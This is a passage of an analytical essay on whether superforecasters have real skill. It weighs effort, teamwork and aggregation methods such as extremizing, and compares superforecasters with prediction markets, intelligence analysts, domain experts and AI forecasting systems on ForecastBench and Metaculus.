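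But noise is a kind of error, and several things can reduce it. A forecaster who averages her view with her teammates' will be less noisy whatever her ability. One who works harder and updates more often will also appear less noisy, because the model treats each person's latest forecast as their current belief, however old it is. If some people have updated and others have not, some of the differences between them will look like noise. The model describes how superforecasters' forecasts were better, but we can't tell from it whether ability, effort or teamwork made them better.

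### How much is effort?

Manheim, himself a superforecaster, thinks the top group mostly tried harder, partly because other people let their forecasts go stale. He also says in *Are superforecasters a real phenomenon* that much the same things predict success at forecasting as at almost anything else: intelligence, time spent and looking for ways to improve. Some of the superforecasters' techniques came from people who had read the psychology of judgment and tried to apply it.

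They came up with others themselves, such as asking the same question about different periods. If an event has a 40% chance of happening within four months, and the risk is steady, it should have about a 12% chance of happening within one month and a 78% chance within a year. Someone whose gut feeling is about 40% for all three periods should revise those estimates. Manheim sees this as ordinary intelligence applied to a problem people care about, not as a special gift.

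He is right that superforecasters worked extraordinarily hard. In Year 2 they made 7.8 forecasts per question, compared with 1.6 for members of ordinary teams. In Atanasov and colleagues' data, an increase from 1.7 to 2.8 forecasts per question was associated with an improvement of 0.03 in Brier score. If every further increase of the same proportion brought the same gain, going from 1.6 to 7.8 would improve the score by about 0.10. This estimate extrapolates well beyond most of the data and assumes that updating improves accuracy, but it shows that effort could account for a lot of their advantage.

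The last-minute revisions that Manheim mentions probably matter less. A forecaster who stays at 50% for most of a 100-day question, then switches to the right answer with certainty two days before it closes, improves her average score by only 0.01. Updating improves scores mostly when people do it weeks earlier.

The scores by period are harder to reconcile with his view. They count only forecasts made during each period, so people who had stopped visiting the site don't worsen the later scores. Superforecasters were still the most accurate in every period. Their forecasts in a question's first week (0.25) were about as accurate as those that untrained people working alone made in its last week (0.26). People's choice of questions may have affected these raw scores, but superforecasters answered an average of 95 of the year's 114 questions, so they had little room to pick easy ones.

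Frequent updating can't explain a lead that already existed in the first week. Atanasov and colleagues found no link between how often people updated and how good their first forecasts were. In the study of 743 forecasters, the effect of updating disappeared when the researchers scored only first forecasts, while the other effects remained strong. Among 175 superforecasters, those who made smaller updates were reliably more accurate, but those who updated more often were not.

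Another kind of effort could still have contributed to the early lead, since people who spent longer on a question before forecasting also did better. GJP checked whether training and ordinary teams helped only because people forecast later or updated more often, and both effects remained. But Mellers and colleagues reported no such check for elite status, where the difference in updating was by far the largest.

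Manheim warns against assuming that more updating would make anyone a better forecaster. He compares frequent updaters to the biggest spenders in online games, who win partly because they care so much about winning. Giving other players money that they had to spend in the game would not turn them into the same kind of player. Likewise, paying people to update might not turn them into superforecasters.

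### The experiment GJP did not run

The elite teams are the other possible source of the early lead. From the day a question opened, superforecasters could pool what they knew, and Mellers and colleagues compare putting them together to a "steroid injection". But joining an ordinary team improved first-week scores by only about 0.04. For elite teams to explain the whole first-week lead of 0.15, moving from an ordinary team to an elite one would have had to help more than three times as much as joining an ordinary team did. That is possible, but it seems more likely that superforecasters also brought better judgment with them.

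To find out, researchers could take people who had scored equally well and randomly assign them to elite teams, ordinary teams or solitary work. If those working alone still beat ordinary solitary forecasters, they must have had their advantage before the experiment. Comparing them with those on ordinary teams would show what teamwork adds, and comparing those on ordinary and elite teams would show what strong teammates add. Giving only half the people in each group the title of superforecaster would show whether the title itself makes a difference. Requiring a random half to revisit every question weekly would test Manheim's theory directly.

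With 20 people in each group, such an experiment would have about an 80% chance of detecting an improvement of 0.9 standard deviations, roughly what elite teams would have needed to cancel out the expected regression to the mean. GJP could therefore have tried it with its first sixty superforecasters, although a reliable test would need more people because teammates influence one another's scores. GJP was also trying to win a tournament, and splitting up its best forecasters might have made its forecasts less accurate.

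## What combined forecasts and comparisons show

GJP won the tournament with combined forecasts, each calculated from many people's estimates. Most of the well-known comparisons with markets, intelligence analysts and AI models also involve combined forecasts, which can be much more accurate than the individual estimates behind them. Suppose ten people all give an event a 65% chance, and it happens. Each of them scores 0.245, and so does their average forecast. In another group, five people say 40% and five say 100%. They do worse individually, averaging 0.36, but their average forecast is 70%, which scores 0.18.

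The average of a group's forecasts always scores better than its members do on average, unless they all make the same forecast. The difference is twice the variance of their forecasts. A group can therefore score well because its members are skilled or because they disagree, and readers can't tell which from its score alone.

### How GJP combined forecasts

GJP's algorithm discounted old forecasts, gave more weight to people with good track records, and then made the combined forecast more extreme. In *Are markets more accurate than polls?*, Dana, Atanasov and colleagues (2019) measured what each step contributed. They studied 535 volunteers whom GJP had randomly assigned to a prediction market in the tournament's third year. Whenever the volunteers placed an order, they also had to state how likely they thought the event was. The researchers combined these stated beliefs on 113 yes-or-no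 questions, using settings they had chosen from an earlier year's data.

| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Plain average of stated beliefs | 0.283 |
| Most recent 20% of beliefs only | 0.249 |
| The same, weighted by track record | 0.217 |
| The same, extremized | 0.210 |
| Market price | 0.227 |
| Average of market price and final combined belief | 0.210 |

The algorithm cut the error by about a quarter without changing anyone's individual forecasts. It took the group's combined forecasts from much less accurate than the market's to slightly more accurate.

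The researchers weighted each person by a number from 0.1 for the worst record to 1 for the best, raised to the fourth power. The best forecaster therefore counted 10,000 times as much as the worst and about 11 times as much as someone halfway between them. Weighting people by their records can help only if those who were accurate before tend to be accurate again, so the improvement from 0.249 to 0.217 is further evidence of lasting skill. Some of the improvement may reflect effort, though, because the weights also favored people who updated often, according to a caption in the paper.

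### Why make a forecast more extreme?

Extremizing made the smallest difference of the three steps, perhaps partly because it came last. It turns a combined probability p into pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ). Setting a to 1 changes nothing, and higher values push the forecast further from 50%. Dana and colleagues used a = 2, which turns 70% into 0.49 / (0.49 + 0.09), or about 84%.

That change improves the expected Brier score only if such events happen more than about 77% of the time, the midpoint between the two forecasts. The score improves by 0.04 if they happen 84% of the time and worsens by the same amount if they happen 70% of the time.

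Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, explain why a crowd's average forecast of 70% is often too cautious. One reason is that probabilities can't go above 100% or below 0%. If the right answer is 95%, people can overestimate it by at most 5 points but underestimate it by up to 95, so random errors pull the average toward 50%. Taking the median instead of the average avoids this problem.

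The other reason, which also applies to medians, is that each forecaster knows only some of the relevant facts and sensibly hedges, while the group as a whole knows more than any member. Suppose an event starts at even odds, and two people each find a different, independent piece of evidence that justifies 70%, or odds of 7 to 3. Someone with both pieces would multiply the odds to get 49 to 9, or 84%. If the two people had read the same article instead, 70% would still be right, and extremizing would make the forecast worse.

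The right amount of extremizing depends on how much information forecasters share. Satopää (2014) takes the success of extremizing on real forecasts as a sign that forecasters disagree largely because they interpret the world differently, not just because they make random errors. But *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (Lichtendahl et al., 2017) shows that the best way to combine forecasts does not always extremize them. Members of an elite team who have discussed a question at length have probably pooled much of their information already, so their average forecast should need less extremizing than that of strangers.

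*Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts*, a post on a forecasting forum, raises the objection that *a* is an extra number researchers can adjust, so they could pick whatever value suits the questions they already have answers to. Dana and colleagues avoided this by fixing *a* in advance.

### Prediction markets

In theory, a market should be hard to beat, because anyone who knows that an event is more likely than its price implies can expect to profit by buying, which pushes the price up. Atanasov, Rescober and colleagues (2017), in *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds*, tested this on 261 events over two tournament seasons. They randomly assigned more than 2,400 people either to trade in a market or to state probabilities in a prediction poll, alone or in teams.

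Market prices were more accurate than the plain average of the polls in both seasons. But team polls beat the market once the researchers discounted old forecasts, weighted people by past performance and recalibrated the result. The polls' advantage was largest at the start of long questions. In Penn Today's *Penn Scientists Show Prediction Polls Can Outdo Prediction Markets*, Tetlock said "you can actually get just as much" from polls as from markets. The polls' results came from ordinary forecasters. The comparison was between randomly assigned groups, so it left out superforecasters, who had earned their places on elite teams.

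Dana and colleagues' experiment is a cleaner test of the two methods because the same people supplied both the prices and the beliefs. The combined beliefs scored 0.210 and the prices 0.227, where lower is better. A forecaster would get those scores by always giving the right answer a probability of 67.6% and 66.3%, respectively. The gap could easily be chance (p = 0.15). Averaging the two forecasts beat prices alone on 85% of the questions, a statistically significant improvement, so the traders' stated beliefs must have contained information that the prices did not reflect.

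The beliefs were more accurate in the first half of the time a question was open, scoring 0.232 to the market's 0.271 (lower scores are better). In the second half, market prices were slightly more accurate, scoring 0.185 to the beliefs' 0.191. The researchers suspected that traders were reluctant to tie up funds for months, or that nobody accepted some of the early offers, but their data supported neither explanation.

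This market had few active traders, and the ten busiest placed a third of all orders. GJP paid people for taking part, not for trading well, so the results may not apply to large markets where people risk their own money.

None of these experiments compares superforecasters with a market. Atanasov and Himmelstein mention later work suggesting that a combined forecast's accuracy may depend more on the skill of the crowd's members than on how researchers collect or combine their estimates. That would be a strong reason to recruit superforecasters, whether they then trade or answer polls. However, Atanasov and Himmelstein summarize this work in only one sentence, and some of it is Atanasov's own.

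### Intelligence analysts and the 30% claim

The most famous claim about superforecasters is that they did about 30% better than intelligence analysts who had classified information. Mellers, Tetlock and their co-authors repeated it in a 2017 article, citing a study by Seth Goldstein and three colleagues. But Goldstein's study had not tested superforecasters separately, which emerged after Leech and Yagudin reviewed the evidence for the consultancy Arb in *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (2022).

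Goldstein and his colleagues compared several ways of combining GJP's forecasts with the prices in a prediction market for intelligence analysts. The plain average of GJP's forecasts was notably less accurate than the analysts' market, while GJP's own prediction market did about as well. The 30% advantage came from the most accurate of some twenty GJP methods, which weighted people by their records, knowledge and psychological test results and then moved the combined forecast closer to 0% or 100%.

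A commenter who checked the data reported that this method drew on thousands of regular forecasters and only a few dozen superforecasters. Leech and Yagudin at first argued that it was still fair to call the result a victory for superforecasters, but they reconsidered and revised their review. Later in March 2022, a representative of Good Judgment confirmed that the study had no pool made up only of superforecasters.

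Choosing the best of twenty methods after the results are in also overstates that method's accuracy. This probably mattered little, because Goldstein's team reported that several other GJP methods were within 2% of the best one. The difference between an algorithm and a market matters much more, since the advantage disappeared when both groups used markets.

Volunteers with public information still did as well as analysts with classified information, which is impressive. But another commenter, who had co-written a white paper on geopolitical forecasting, pointed out that we don't know whether the analysts were answering questions in their own specialties. An expert on the Horn of Africa, for example, may have been forecasting the price of the ruble. Secrecy also limits how many people can trade in a classified market, which tends to make its prices less accurate. A fair test would give superforecasters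 and analysts the same questions and combine their answers in the same way. Leech and Yagudin knew of no study that had done so.

### Specialists in other fields

Leech and Yagudin also looked for studies comparing skilled generalists with experts in a subject, and found surprisingly few. In some, the experts had aims other than accuracy or were too few to make a good combined forecast. The best study found that forecasters and health professionals performed about equally well. Only one study, an unpublished extension of earlier work on disease forecasts, compared a crowd of forecasters with a crowd of experts. The forecasters did about 3% better.

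Warren Hatch, the head of Good Judgment, replied that most of the research in the review did not include superforecasters. He is right, so those studies can't show whether superforecasters beat experts. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament did include superforecasters, and they roughly matched experts who answered questions in their own fields.

Leech and Yagudin suspected that expertise helps more in complex subjects such as machine learning, although they gave this only a 40% chance. Later results support their suspicion. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) scored predictions against 18 months of progress in AI. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most. AI experts came closer but still underestimated it, and the leaders of AI companies were only a little too optimistic. These findings and the Existential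 Risk Persuasion Tournament's results on AI are good reasons not to prefer superforecasters to specialists when forecasting AI.

### AI models

Karger, Bastani, Tetlock and colleagues (2025) introduced ForecastBench, a test that compares AI systems with superforecasters. Half of its questions concern data series such as stock prices and interest rates. The other half come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, and more of these require judgment about one-off events.

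In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. If the best of them, from the company Cassi AI, were as accurate as the superforecasters, a gap as large as the observed one would arise by chance about 41% of the time. This does not prove that the two are equally accurate, but Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters on the market questions, which no AI had done before.

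The superforecasters' score is the median of a group's forecasts from July 2024. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* objected that this was unfair to the AI, because a crowd's median is usually more accurate than any one member. This is a good objection to comparisons with a single model, but it applies less to Cassi's system, which combines forecasts from several models.

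Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions and so has a commercial interest in the answer, thinks the test was unfair to the humans. Its *Not So Fast* objects to comparing improving AI systems with a two-year-old human score. The superforecasters also worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts. Its *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* adds that they faced many questions under severe time pressure, with about eight people answering each one, compared with at least 16 in the company's typical projects.

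These are fair criticisms. Superforecasters in GJP updated their forecasts far more than other people and worked in elite teams, and ForecastBench does not capture any benefit from either. The July result is evidence that AI can match a group of superforecasters who each make a quick, independent forecast, but it does not show how AI would do against a practiced team that revises its forecasts over months.

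The human forecasts are also old enough that the superforecasters and the newest systems have never answered the same questions. On market questions, ForecastBench deals with this by comparing each forecaster with the market price on the day forecasts were due. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of the published data, reports scores on a 0-to-2 scale where lower is better. On the 57 market questions that had resolved, the superforecasters' median scored 0.166 and market prices scored 0.201, a lead of 0.035 with a margin of error from 0.003 to 0.071. Cassi's lead over the market, on other questions, was 0.044. The difference between the two leads is far too small to show which forecaster is better.

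Good Judgment also suspects that AI systems do well by copying market prices, which ForecastBench supplies with the questions. One model's forecasts correlated with the prices at 0.994. Copying can raise scores. Dominus reports that ForecastBench's basic models scored 51.5 on market questions without the prices and 68.1 with them, on a scale where always answering 50% earns 50 and perfect forecasts earn 100. Repeating the prices unchanged would have earned about 71.

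The superforecasters also saw the market prices, and one of them wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right." Dominus tested 527 entries against the due-date market price. Of these, 442 were significantly worse, and none was significantly better after allowing for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest.

Dominus argues that these two deserve a more lenient test because other people had singled them out before the analysis, and both pass it. This is reasonable for the superforecasters, who were the human reference group from the start, but less convincing for Cassi's system, which drew attention because it had already scored well on many of the same questions. So ForecastBench offers modest evidence that superforecasters can beat a market even without teammates, though only for their median and not for each of them.

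Good Judgment also says that superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on US interest rate decisions, and cites a Financial Times comparison in which an AI system only matched the market. In September 2025, superforecasters put the chance of a rate cut at 100% while the market was in the low 90s, and the Federal Reserve cut rates. But going from 92% to 100% improves a Brier score by only 0.013, and a forecast of 100% gets the worst possible score when it is wrong. Showing a reliable advantage would take many such decisions.

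The Forecasting Research Institute planned a new round with superforecasters for fall 2026, but no results seem to have appeared by early December. In mid-November, Alexander (2026) still relied on the July finding in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*.

A different contest, on the forecasting platform Metaculus, does have fresh human forecasts. Good Judgment had pointed to Metaculus, saying that its professional forecasters beat AI "by a large margin" every time. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals led a team of the ten best bots by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025. Their lead fell to 1.25 points in the spring of 2026 and to 0.26 that summer, when it was not statistically distinguishable from zero. These professionals are not GJP's superforecasters, but they competed live against the bots, team against team.

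The team of the ten best bots practically tied with the team of professionals, although professionals took the top four individual places on the summer leaderboard. A team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12 points, so choosing skilled members matters for AI crowds as well.

In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) thinks AI is close to skilled humans but compares the recent tournaments to exhibition matches. He works with an AI forecasting company, so he has no obvious reason to play down AI's success. The tests also provide little evidence about conditional questions, such as how a policy would change the chance of a recession. Experts who spoke to Alexander thought AI was still worse than top superforecasters at these questions and were preparing a test to measure the gap.
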